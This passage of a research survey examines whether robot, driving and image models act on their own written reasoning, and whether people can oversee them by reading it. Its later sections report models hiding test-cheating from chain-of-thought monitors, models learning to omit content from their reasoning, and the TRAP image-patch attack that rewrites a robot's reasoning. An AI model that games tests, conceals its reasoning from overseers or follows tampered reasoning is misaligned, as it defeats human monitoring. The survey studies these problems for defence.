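Supplying the reasoning during training helped a little, and teaching the model to write the reasoning as well helped much more. This supports the idea that learning to write the reasoning improves the network's features. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit, because meaningless tokens lowered the success rate.

In simulation, a model that had learned to reason gained 9.0 points over the actions-only model without writing the text, compared with 9.2 with the text. On the real robot, the models that skipped the text gained 10 and 19 points, compared with 27 for the model that wrote it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were uniform enough for the model to memorise the reasoning. The real robot's tasks were more varied, and on these the model trained with some reasoning left out picked the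 wrong object or hit an obstacle more often when it didn't write the text first.

The real-robot results suggest that the text can also help while the robot is working, but they don't show how much, because the models differed in their training as well as in whether they wrote text. Lin and colleagues give the same warning about their comparison of models that reason before deciding with models that reason after.

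Some developers no longer have their models generate text before acting. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) trains a robot's action features to match an encoding of the reasoning, then discards the reasoning before deployment. *TacitVLA* (2026) keeps reasoning as a training target but has the model write it while the robot is already moving. This saves time, because some robots that write first choose actions only once every two or three seconds. But text written during a movement can't explain how the model chose that movement.

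### Robots that neglect words

Several studies found that robot models make little use of their instructions. Most of these models write no text plan, so the studies don't directly test whether models follow their plans. But a plan, like an instruction, has to influence the robot through words, and the training data can make either one unnecessary.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model with no instructions at all and compared it with a normal one.

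| Tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO-Goal is the one set where the scene doesn't give away the task, and 9.8% is about what guessing among its ten tasks would achieve. Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality. If ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera image, then

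I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the conditional mutual information introduced earlier, now between the instruction and the action. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. If a robot's training data always pair a particular scene with the same instruction, the right side is zero, and the model gains nothing by learning to use the instruction. The same bound applies if we replace the instruction with a text plan and the image with the model's whole input.

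The experiment shows that a model can work without words, but not that a normally trained model ignores them. To test that, researchers have to change the instructions given to a model after training. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on the Object tasks stayed about the same. When they named a different object in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that followed nearly the same path when its instruction was a string of random letters. The robot also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, so it was repeating a learned movement without checking the instruction or the scene.

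*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) repeated the object swap with four newer models. In simulation, the robots went for the object they had learned to pick up in that scene in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named object in at most 13.0%. On real robots, the two models tested went for the newly named object in 10.8% and 4.2% of trials.

The instruction still had an effect, however. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence cut the success rate of π0.5, one of the four models, from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal tasks. Small classifiers could also identify the newly named object from the models' hidden states. The models had therefore processed the new instruction, but it rarely determined which object the robot chose. Similarly, ORION's own text affects its path but does not determine it.

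Some words affect a model's output more than others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) changed the internal signals of two of the same models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Empty instructions and words for directions had a strong effect, so these models do respond to language, but rephrased instructions and names of absent objects had little effect. A text plan that names a direction might influence a robot more than one that names an object, although nobody has tested this on text plans.

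### The right text with the wrong movement

A robot can choose the object its text names and still fail to pick it up. Jiang and colleagues recorded both where the arm headed and whether it finished the task. After the swap in simulation, π0.5 headed for the original object in 86.5% of trials but completed the original task in 69.5%, so in 17% of trials it chose its target and then failed to finish.

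Small physical changes can cause such failures even when the instruction stays the same. When Fei and colleagues shifted the camera, the success rate of UniVLA, a robot model, fell from 95.2% to 4.3%. When they changed the arm's starting position, the success rate of π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. A text plan such as "pick up the bowl" would have been just as correct after these changes. The robot that Wu and colleagues tested, which wrote correct plans but failed to execute them, may have had the same weakness.

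Changing the camera view may also prevent a model from locating the object, so these results don't show whether the weakness is in perception or in control of the arm. Better text is unlikely to help much in either case.

### Vague text and late text

Some outputs only appear to depart from the text because the text leaves a choice open. A robot can follow "Pick up the cup" by gripping the rim or the handle, so a reader who expected the handle may wrongly conclude that the robot ignored its text. Training data add to this ambiguity. According to *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, developers usually pair a whole robot movement with one short instruction, without linking parts of the instruction to parts of the movement. A model trained this way has no examples that show how "gently" or "from the left" should change the movement.

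More detailed training examples can supply that link. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that after training on instructions that also specified how to act, robots responded to such instructions in most episodes. Their success rates didn't consistently improve, possibly because the robots could often solve the tasks without the instruction. So a robot could follow its text more closely without its benchmark score changing.

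Text can also be correct when the model writes it and wrong by the time the robot acts. Language models are slower than the networks that control movement, so fast robots often run the two separately and reuse the language model's last output for several actions. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch "context staleness". If o_t is the observation at time t, s_t the state of the robot's body, c the language model's output and Δ its delay, the action a_t comes from

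a_t = π(s_t, o_t, c_{t−Δ})

The robot's observation is current, but its text guidance is Δ seconds old. If the text tells the robot to reach for a cup that someone has since moved, the robot must depart from the text to succeed.

*Acting While Understanding* (2026) measured the effect of this delay for UniVLA on the LIBERO-Long tasks. Reusing old guidance lowered success from 92.0% to 85.2%. Training with delayed guidance raised it to 89.0%, and also giving the model its recent actions raised it to 91.2%. The reused guidance consisted of internal features, not readable text, but old text should cause the same problem. A robot that performs well with old guidance has probably learned to rely more on its current observations, so its text is a weaker indication of what it will do.

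### An agent that mostly follows its reasoning

Text-only agents show that models don't always bypass their reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze made of text characters to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, it wrote its reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down.

The researchers paired the maze position from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that led to a different move. They did this 396 times, cutting the reasoning after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. The model gave the move that belonged to the reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67%, depending on where the reasoning was cut, and the move that belonged to the maze position only 13 to 17%.

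Adding a single sentence could also change the model's decision. When the researchers wrote that its second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mostly from the sentence's content.

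The contrast with DriveMind probably depends on how much the model can work out before it writes. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the maze agent gave its eventual move an average probability of only 35%, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The maze contains everything needed to find the best move, but the model apparently needs the text to work it out. A driving model can get close to the right path by continuing the car's recent course. A maze move is also a single word, so carrying it out takes no physical skill.

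Even here, the text isn't a complete account of the decision. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In three cases, the model chose a direction that it correctly described as blocked by a wall when asked separately. These results all come from one small model in one maze.

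### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can apply to the same model. The table lists an observation that would suggest each one, including interference from surrounding text, which affects image models such as Bagel.

| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Edits to the text have little effect until experimenters remove the input that gives away the answer |
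| Training aid | Skipping the text costs nothing, but an otherwise identical model that never learned to write it performs worse |
| Neglect of language | Edits to the text don't redirect the output even when no other input identifies the right choice |
| Lack of skill | The robot heads for whatever object the edited text names, but fails to complete the task |
| Vague text | Outputs differ in ways the text allows, and adding a detail to the text removes the difference |
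| Late text | The mismatch disappears when experimenters freeze the scene while the model writes |
| Interference | The output improves when experimenters keep the plan and delete the text around it |

No experiment has yet tested whether DriveMind's text has little influence on the car's path because the model uses the record of the car's motion as a shortcut, or whether the model would neglect the text even without that record. Song and colleagues swapped the stated decision only in the model that had the record. Making the same swap in the model trained without it, and measuring the change in path in metres, would show whether the text then has more influence.

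## Can a model be made to follow its text?

Correcting a model's text, as TRUST does, achieves little if the actions don't follow it. Developers have tried to make actions follow the text by checking them against it while the model runs, and by rewarding agreement during training. They could also remove the inputs that let a model act without using its text. Agreement usually improves, but few experiments have tested whether the output then depends on what the text means.

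### Trying out several actions

Wu and colleagues define the *embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap* as the mismatch between a text plan and the physical outcome of the actions that come after it. Their robot's plans for familiar tasks were already correct, so they did not change the text and instead developed SEAL, which selects better actions without further training.

SEAL uses the randomness in the robot's movements. Given the same scene and plan, the robot may reach for the soup on one attempt and the cream cheese on another. After the model writes "pick up the soup", SEAL has it generate ten action sequences, each ending when the model would switch back to writing. A simulator supplies the camera images along the way, because the model needs a new image to choose each action. GPT-4o then receives the plan, the episode's first image and the predicted final image, and judges whether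 the sequence fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

With SEAL, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks, a reported gain of 8%. On tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways, SEAL did up to 15% better than earlier methods. When the camera angle and background changed, the robot succeeded in only 45% of attempts, but that was over 17 points more than the next best method.

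SEAL can't help if none of the ten sequences fulfils the plan. Suppose each sequence independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the judge also makes mistakes. If it accepts good sequences with probability a and bad ones with probability b, and a fraction p of the sequences are good, then the first accepted sequence is good with probability

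pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For p = 20%, a = 90% and b = 10%, this is 69%, no matter how many sequences the robot tries. Wu and colleagues found that each additional sequence helped less.

The need for a simulator is a larger obstacle. The tests ran in simulation, so SEAL could predict outcomes with copies of the robot's simulated environment. A physical robot would need a digital replica of its surroundings or a learned model that predicts what the robot will see, and either could be wrong. Generating and checking ten sequences took 347 milliseconds, mostly because of GPT-4o.

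SEAL should make the robot's behaviour depend on the text plan even if the robot model ignores it, because GPT-4o uses the plan to choose among ten action sequences. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o should reject the sequences that end with the soup. The robot would pick up the butter if at least one of the ten sequences ended with it. For the same reason, SEAL would make the robot carry out a wrong plan more reliably.

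### A consistency reward for driving

Reinforcement learning can reward agreement between text and output during training, so that the model needs no judge when it runs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced NVIDIA's driving model of that name, describes a reward based on simple rules. A program converts the predicted trajectory into basic manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and direction match, and 0 if either differs or the text contains no recognisable decision.

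The model produces several pairs of text and trajectory for the same scene. If pair i earns reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes pairs with a positive advantage more likely. The developers also rewarded safe driving and reasoning that matched a reference text. Another model graded the match from 0 to 5. The table shows the effect of each combination of rewards.

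| Training | Average error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but made the trajectory match it less often. Adding a reward for consistency between the two raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85 and also made the trajectories more accurate. In one example, the original model's text described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. After training, the trajectory included both the stop and the acceleration.

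The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5 when the developers added the consistency reward, while the average error fell by 27 centimetres. This suggests that the trajectories changed at least partly to fit the text. But the consistency score apparently uses the same rules as the reward, so it may overstate the improvement. The experiment also used a small version of the model with half a billion parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's trajectory tokens, but the finished model drives using a path from a separate action module, so the gain may not carry over fully.

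### Pinocchio's five links

In the human evaluation mentioned earlier, Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately compared the trajectories with the recorded drive. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the text also improved. But trajectories often got better when neither text fitted the scene, and sometimes when the text got worse.

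The researchers wanted a reward that covers the whole trace, because a car can do what its text states for reasons that make no sense. Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, then 24 points of a six-second trajectory. Their critic, Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent. The reward adds the logarithms of these probabilities:

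r = log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅

A single bad link therefore lowers the reward sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the reward is −0.53, but if one drops to 0.1, the reward falls to −2.72. The full training reward also includes terms for an accurate trajectory and the right format.

To train Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 traces. Some came from existing annotations or from the driving model itself. They made others by swapping parts between records or having Gemini 3.1 Pro insert a contradiction. Gemini then labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent. Four people labelled 100 of the traces to check Gemini's labels, but nobody compared Pinocchio's labels directly with people's. Pinocchio's accuracy in the table is its agreement with Gemini on 250 other examples, weighted so that consistent and inconsistent links count equally.

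The three columns on the right show the percentage of consistent links after different kinds of training. Training used driving scenes from the United States, and testing used about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The general judge is an ordinary vision-language model that compares the driving model's response with a reference.

| Link | Gemini agrees with most people | Pinocchio's accuracy | Trained for trajectory only | Trained with general judge | Trained with Pinocchio |
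|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 87% | 81% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 87% | 78% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95% | 94% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 88% | 88% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 88% | 90% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | – | 87% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

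Before reinforcement learning, only 27.7% of traces were consistent on all five links. Pinocchio helped most with the two links that involve the trajectory. The general judge did better on the two that depend on understanding the scene, where Pinocchio is least accurate. The second link is also less clear than its name suggests, because Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image, not the scene description.

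The gain in consistency came with a small loss of accuracy. The average error was 4.17 metres with trajectory-only training and 4.32 metres with Pinocchio, an increase of 3.7%, although the paper's text gives the figure as about 5%.

Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores. If Gemini has a systematic bias, Pinocchio will have learned some of it, and training with Pinocchio will have produced traces that Gemini scores too highly. This could explain Pinocchio's advantage over the general judge, which is only 3.9 points overall. The 18-point lead over trajectory-only training is harder to explain this way.

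In the painted-hazard test described earlier, the model trained with Pinocchio did best, but its text and trajectory both responded properly together in only five of the 66 scenes (7.6%). Judged separately, the trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes and the text in 12. So in at least nine scenes, the trajectory reacted to a hazard that the text didn't clearly identify or plan for. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, but the result suggests that camera information still reaches the trajectory without going through the text.

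### Rewarding each step between text and pictures

When a model alternates between text and pictures, either can fail to follow the other. Li and colleagues, who described the model that drew its maze path through walls, developed a training method, MoTiF, that addresses each failure separately. Neither part of the method rewards a correct final answer, because a model can reach one by luck after drawing a wrong picture.

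The first part teaches the model to check its pictures. The researchers replaced one picture in each correct solution with a wrong one. Gemini then wrote a continuation that pointed out the error and either carried on from what the picture should have shown or asked for a new drawing. The researchers trained Bagel to write such continuations, but excluded the wrong pictures from its drawing loss so that it wouldn't learn to draw them.

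The second part trains the drawing. Bagel receives a correct solution up to and including a drawing instruction, and generates 16 pictures. A judge model compares each picture with the correct one and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The text is fixed during this step, so the model can't earn the reward by changing the instruction to suit its picture.

The drawing rewards raised the average share of correct pictures from 64.7% to 70.9%. The share of texts with a correct reading of the preceding picture fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.5%. The published percentages are consistent with tests of only 75 to 125 examples per puzzle, so some of the improvement in the pictures could be chance. In the speech experiment described earlier, distillation improved the written answers, but much of that improvement did not carry over to the speech.

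Final accuracy on the puzzles rose from 25.4% for the original Bagel to 67.2% after the first part and 71.0% after both, so most of the gain came before the drawing rewards. The first part also gave Bagel thousands of worked solutions to the same kinds of puzzle. The main comparison doesn't include a model that learned from those solutions without the wrong pictures, so it isn't clear how much the error-checking contributed.

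Bagel also has the original puzzle as input while it draws. It may have learned in training to work out the next picture from the puzzle instead of the instruction. One could test this by giving it an instruction for a different move and checking whether it draws that move.

### Changing the text to fit the action

A reward for agreement doesn't specify whether the action should change to fit the text or the text should change to fit the action. If R(z, y) is the reward for text z and output y, training increases

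E[R] = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | z, x) · R(z, y)

where the sum runs over all texts and outputs. Changing either probability can increase it. Suppose a car chooses its actions from the camera image alone and brakes in 50 of 100 scenes. It writes "brake" in 30 of those and "continue" in the other 70 scenes, so its text and actions agree 80% of the time. Training can raise this to 100% by teaching it to write "brake" in the remaining 20 scenes where it brakes. The car would drive exactly as before, and editing its text would still have no effect.

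Vague text can also get the reward. Foutter and colleagues told Gemini to count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about movement. Their own model must also name a manoeuvre from the fixed list, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. The rules for Alpamayo-R1 are stricter, since text without a clear decision gets no reward.

The hazard test used by Foutter and colleagues changed only the images, so it can't rule out that the actions bypass the text. Better driving can't rule that out either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that having driving models reason about "what if" situations mainly changed how often they chose each manoeuvre and did little to ground their decisions in what the cameras showed.

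Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward that comes closer to causal dependence. The model compares how probable its own trajectory is after its own reasoning z and after five substituted texts z̃ₖ that imply a different manoeuvre:

r = tanh(10 · [p(y | z, x) − ⅕ Σ p(y | z̃ₖ, x)])

Only 43.9% of the resulting traces were consistent on all five links, hardly more than with trajectory-only training. The reward may still have created dependence, because consistency doesn't measure dependence. A car that always turned right after writing "left", and left after writing "right", would be inconsistent every time but could still score well on this reward.

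So rewarding either agreement or dependence doesn't guarantee the other. A better method might replace the model's text with a different but feasible decision and reward the model if its new trajectory carries out that decision. The model couldn't earn this reward by rewriting its text, because the text would come from outside the model.

### Training the actions while the text stays fixed

Zhang, Xia and colleagues came close to this in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) with a robot method called CoRAct. The robot's text plan is mostly numbers. It specifies how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should be open or closed, and where it should end up in the camera image.

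The robot generates a movement by refining random noise in ten steps, so different noise leads to different movements. Zhang and colleagues froze the whole model, including the part that writes the text, and trained a small additional network to choose better noise. In each training example, the text comes from a recorded demonstration, and the robot generates eight movements. One reward measures how closely a movement matches the text. For another reward, the model predicts the camera image after the movement, without access to the text, and a program checks whether the gripper in that image is where the text places it.

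This training does SEAL's trial and error before the robot runs, so the running robot generates a single movement and needs neither a simulator nor a judge. Agreement about the gripper's state rose from 69.8% to 91.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. The text-writing part of the model didn't change, so the model can't have achieved this by changing its text. Task success rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on the VLABench benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on the RoboCasa benchmark.

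The researchers also changed the text after training, using GPT-5.6 Sol to correct the robot's plan when it was wrong. The table gives success rates on two tasks.

| Task | CoRAct training | Robot's own text | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower | No | 24% | 52% |
| Inserting a flower | Yes | 26% | 66% |
| Handling a chemistry tube | No | 22% | 40% |
| Handling a chemistry tube | Yes | 30% | 52% |

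Corrections helped even without CoRAct, so the robot was already using its text. They helped more with CoRAct, adding 40 points instead of 28 on the flower task and 22 instead of 18 on the tube task. If each figure comes from 50 attempts, as in the main tests on this benchmark, chance could explain the extra gain. The results are still more direct evidence that the text affects the robot's actions than an agreement score is.

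They may not apply to ordinary language. A plan that gives the distance and direction of a movement is almost an action already, whereas "pick up the soup" leaves the robot to work out the movement. Zhang and colleagues leave such higher-level plans to future work.

Manalu and colleagues compared two Alpamayo driving models, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of training for driving. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded more to the meaning of edited text than the older Alpamayo-R1 did. If that training used the rewards described above, it may have increased content sensitivity as well as agreement. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

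### Removing the side path

Rewards don't remove the other inputs that a model can use instead of its text. For example, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's action module can draw on the camera images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the reasoning at every layer. Without the other inputs, the module would have to use the reasoning.

All eight image models that Yang and colleagues tested drew more accurately when given only the refined prompt. But Song and colleagues' driving models became much less accurate without the written record of the car's motion and route, even though they still had their images.

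A text detailed enough to replace those inputs would be slow to write. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model writes about 40 tokens of reasoning in 70 milliseconds, and its whole response takes 99 milliseconds, just within the usual limit of 100. Writing the trajectory as 127 tokens takes 222 milliseconds alone. A text that detailed would also be a list of control values, which wouldn't explain anything to a reader.

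Another approach keeps the inputs but changes the training. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) first trains a robot model to predict actions from the camera alone, then freezes that part and trains only the part that uses the instruction, so any further improvement has to come from the instruction. Developers could do the same with a text plan, but this would help only if the plan contained something the camera didn't show. On RoboCasa, the robot model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions did almost as well as the normal one, so text can add little on such tasks.

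A more practical design might hide only the input that would otherwise determine the decision. DeepThinkVLA could read its instruction and write its reasoning, then choose its actions from only the reasoning and the camera image. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, the reasoning would be the only source of the goal. The robot already succeeded more often than not when Trinh and colleagues gave it the right reasoning with a wrong instruction. A model trained for this design would probably do better, because no instruction would contradict its reasoning.

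Hiding the instruction would also remove a safeguard. With the right instruction, DeepThinkVLA usually succeeded even when its reasoning named the wrong objects. Without it, the robot could not recover the right goal from its inputs, and most of those episodes would probably fail.

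## Can people oversee a model through its text plan?

Even if a robot follows its text plan closely, the plan helps a supervisor only if they read it and step in before something goes wrong. A text plan that allows this is an *inspection point*, a place where a person or program can see what a model is about to do and stop or change it. People also hope to use text plans to explain accidents afterwards, which can be done more slowly but needs a more complete text.

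### What an inspection point needs

People can oversee a model through its text plan only if the plan includes everything that matters for safety. If a robot is about to knock over a glass, a reader can't learn this from a plan that mentions only the soup. The output also has to follow the plan, and the reader has to understand the plan well enough to spot a problem and have time to act.

Researchers can score some of this for text-only models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate *legibility* and *coverage*. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Reasoning gets full marks for legibility if a person can understand it without help, and for coverage if it contains every step needed to reach the output. The overall score is √(legibility × coverage), so perfectly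 clear text scores zero if it omits everything important. Neither rating measures whether a robot would follow the text or whether anyone could stop the robot in time.

A weakness in any requirement limits how well oversight works. Suppose the text reveals a harmful action with probability c, the reader then recognises it with probability r, and the reader's response comes in time with probability t. The chance of preventing the harm is c · r · t, which is 73% if each probability is 90%. If the reader responds by editing the text, the output must also follow the edit, and a 90% chance of that lowers the total to 66%.

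### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which reason in human language offer a "unique opportunity" for safety. The paper proposes having an automated monitor read a model's reasoning and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

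They give two reasons why this might work. First, a model may need to write out its reasoning to succeed at hard tasks. As a transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then takes it in as input. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks anyway. This habit is less dependable, but it has exposed misbehaviour, as when models cheating in training wrote "Let's hack".

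Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand most of this text because models learn to use language as people do. They present monitoring as an additional safeguard, not as proof that a model is safe. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes monitoring as a powerful but fragile tool.

Similarly, according to Trinh and colleagues, developers of robots that reason in text present that text as a way for people to understand and correct a robot's plan. The human corrections described earlier, which helped a robot with hard tasks, support this view. In speech, Qwen3-Omni's design lets a safety filter change the script before the model speaks it.

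The working-memory argument is weaker for models that speak, draw or move. When a model generates sound or action tokens one after another, those tokens also carry results from late layers back to early ones. A diffusion module also feeds its unfinished picture or movement back into itself at each step. A long calculation could therefore pass through sounds, pixels or movements that nobody can read as reasoning, although it is unclear how much models use these routes. The driving models that planned equally well without text also suggest that many physical actions take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues themselves leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

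### Necessary text can still leave out a cause

Text that a model needs for its answer may not mention everything that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model may have to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it could take the patient's age into account without mentioning it.

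They tested this by adding and removing facts about patients. If the model reaches the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when a fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, then the fact must have contributed to at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if including the patient's sex raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, R is 20%. If the reasoning included the main influences on the model's answers, it would mention the effect of sex in at least 20% of the correct answers. The researchers counted the text as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it.

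On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the reasoning was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. These results come from text-only models, and a language model judged what the reasoning mentioned. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that monitoring works better when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for.

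Driving models could have the same weakness. A model might rely on its text plan to decide between stopping and turning, but respond to a wet road through its camera images alone. Someone reading "slow down for the pedestrian" would not learn that the wet road had also affected the braking.

### Reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

Korbak and colleagues warned that text-based oversight might not last. More reinforcement learning could make models' reasoning less readable, and rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach them to leave things out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some reassurance, since a model that can't control its reasoning text would have difficulty hiding anything in it.

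By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write. Pachocki treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

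AISI's tests support the same conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

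Training can reverse some of the damage. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its output is more probable after its own reasoning than after other reasoning it wrote for the same prompt. This increases the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) introduced earlier. In one experiment, a model had learned to write code that cheated on tests and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. After the new training, the monitor still missed most of the cheating, but it caught 37.4%, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

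This method probably wouldn't help with a car whose path doesn't depend on its text. That path is equally probable after any text, so the reward is always zero. The method also deliberately limits how much the outputs that follow a given text can change. It is therefore better suited to fixing text that leaves things out than to fixing outputs that don't depend on the text.

### Tone, pixels, speed and tampering

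Some harmful content exists only in the sound or the picture. A text filter can't detect a mocking tone of voice, for example. A refined prompt for "a man speaking at a podium" doesn't specify his face, so the picture could resemble a real politician even if the text looks harmless. A user's voice or an input image can also affect such details directly, without going through the text plan. Catching this kind of harmful content requires checking the sound or picture itself.

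Text can also be too coarse for controlling movement. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) point out in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that a single written step may cover many blocks of actions, so it gives little information about the movement needed at a given moment. For example, a robot could follow "put the cup on the shelf" exactly and still hit someone with its arm.

Checking the text also takes time. Karnik and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 needed 2.27 seconds per step on a data-centre processor when using TRUST, the method that corrects reasoning as the model writes it. This was about 81% longer than without TRUST. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 32 metres in that time. Monitoring without correction takes less computation, because the second model doesn't have to score ten possible next words at each step. But Alpamayo-R1 can respond in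 a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to read and approve every trace.

Finally, anyone who can edit the text can misuse it. Trinh and colleagues stress that a wrong text can damage a robot's behaviour through the same influence that lets a correct text repair it. An attacker would need control of part of the software that runs the model, but no access to the room or the camera. Trinh and colleagues also describe an attack called TRAP, which alters a robot's reasoning through a patch designed for that purpose and placed in the camera image. When TRAP's developers paired reasoning with a mismatched instruction, a robot model called GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never the one in the instruction, but other models behaved differently.

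This creates a trade-off, since training a robot to follow its text more closely also makes tampering with that text more effective. A safety check should therefore examine the exact text that the action module receives, as late as possible, because an attacker can change the text after an earlier check.

### Can the reader recognise a mistake?

The second model in TRUST can also serve as a monitor that reads the text and the camera images before the car acts. It agreed with an AI judge on 88.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces. Of every 100 traces, about 24 were wrong, and the monitor caught 21 of them. It also flagged about 8 correct traces, so more than a quarter of its alarms were false. False alarms might be less common in ordinary driving, because the researchers built their dataset from scenes where the model's traces contradicted each other. With a different judge, the monitor caught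 only 71.2% of the wrong traces.

For the robot DeepThinkVLA, the monitor caught 83.6% of the wrong claims and flagged 13.4% of the correct ones. For both the robot and the car, the monitor checked whether the text fitted the scene, not whether the model would do what it had written. A correct plan would therefore pass even if the car then did something else.

Mistakes in technical reasoning are harder to recognise. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three language models assess analyses of software vulnerabilities. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, its verdicts matched human labels 42% of the time, although always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury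 labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human labels much more closely than the jury did (κ = 0.56 compared with about 0.15), so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the jury's poor agreement. A claim such as "the light is green" should be easier to check, as long as the monitor can see the right light.

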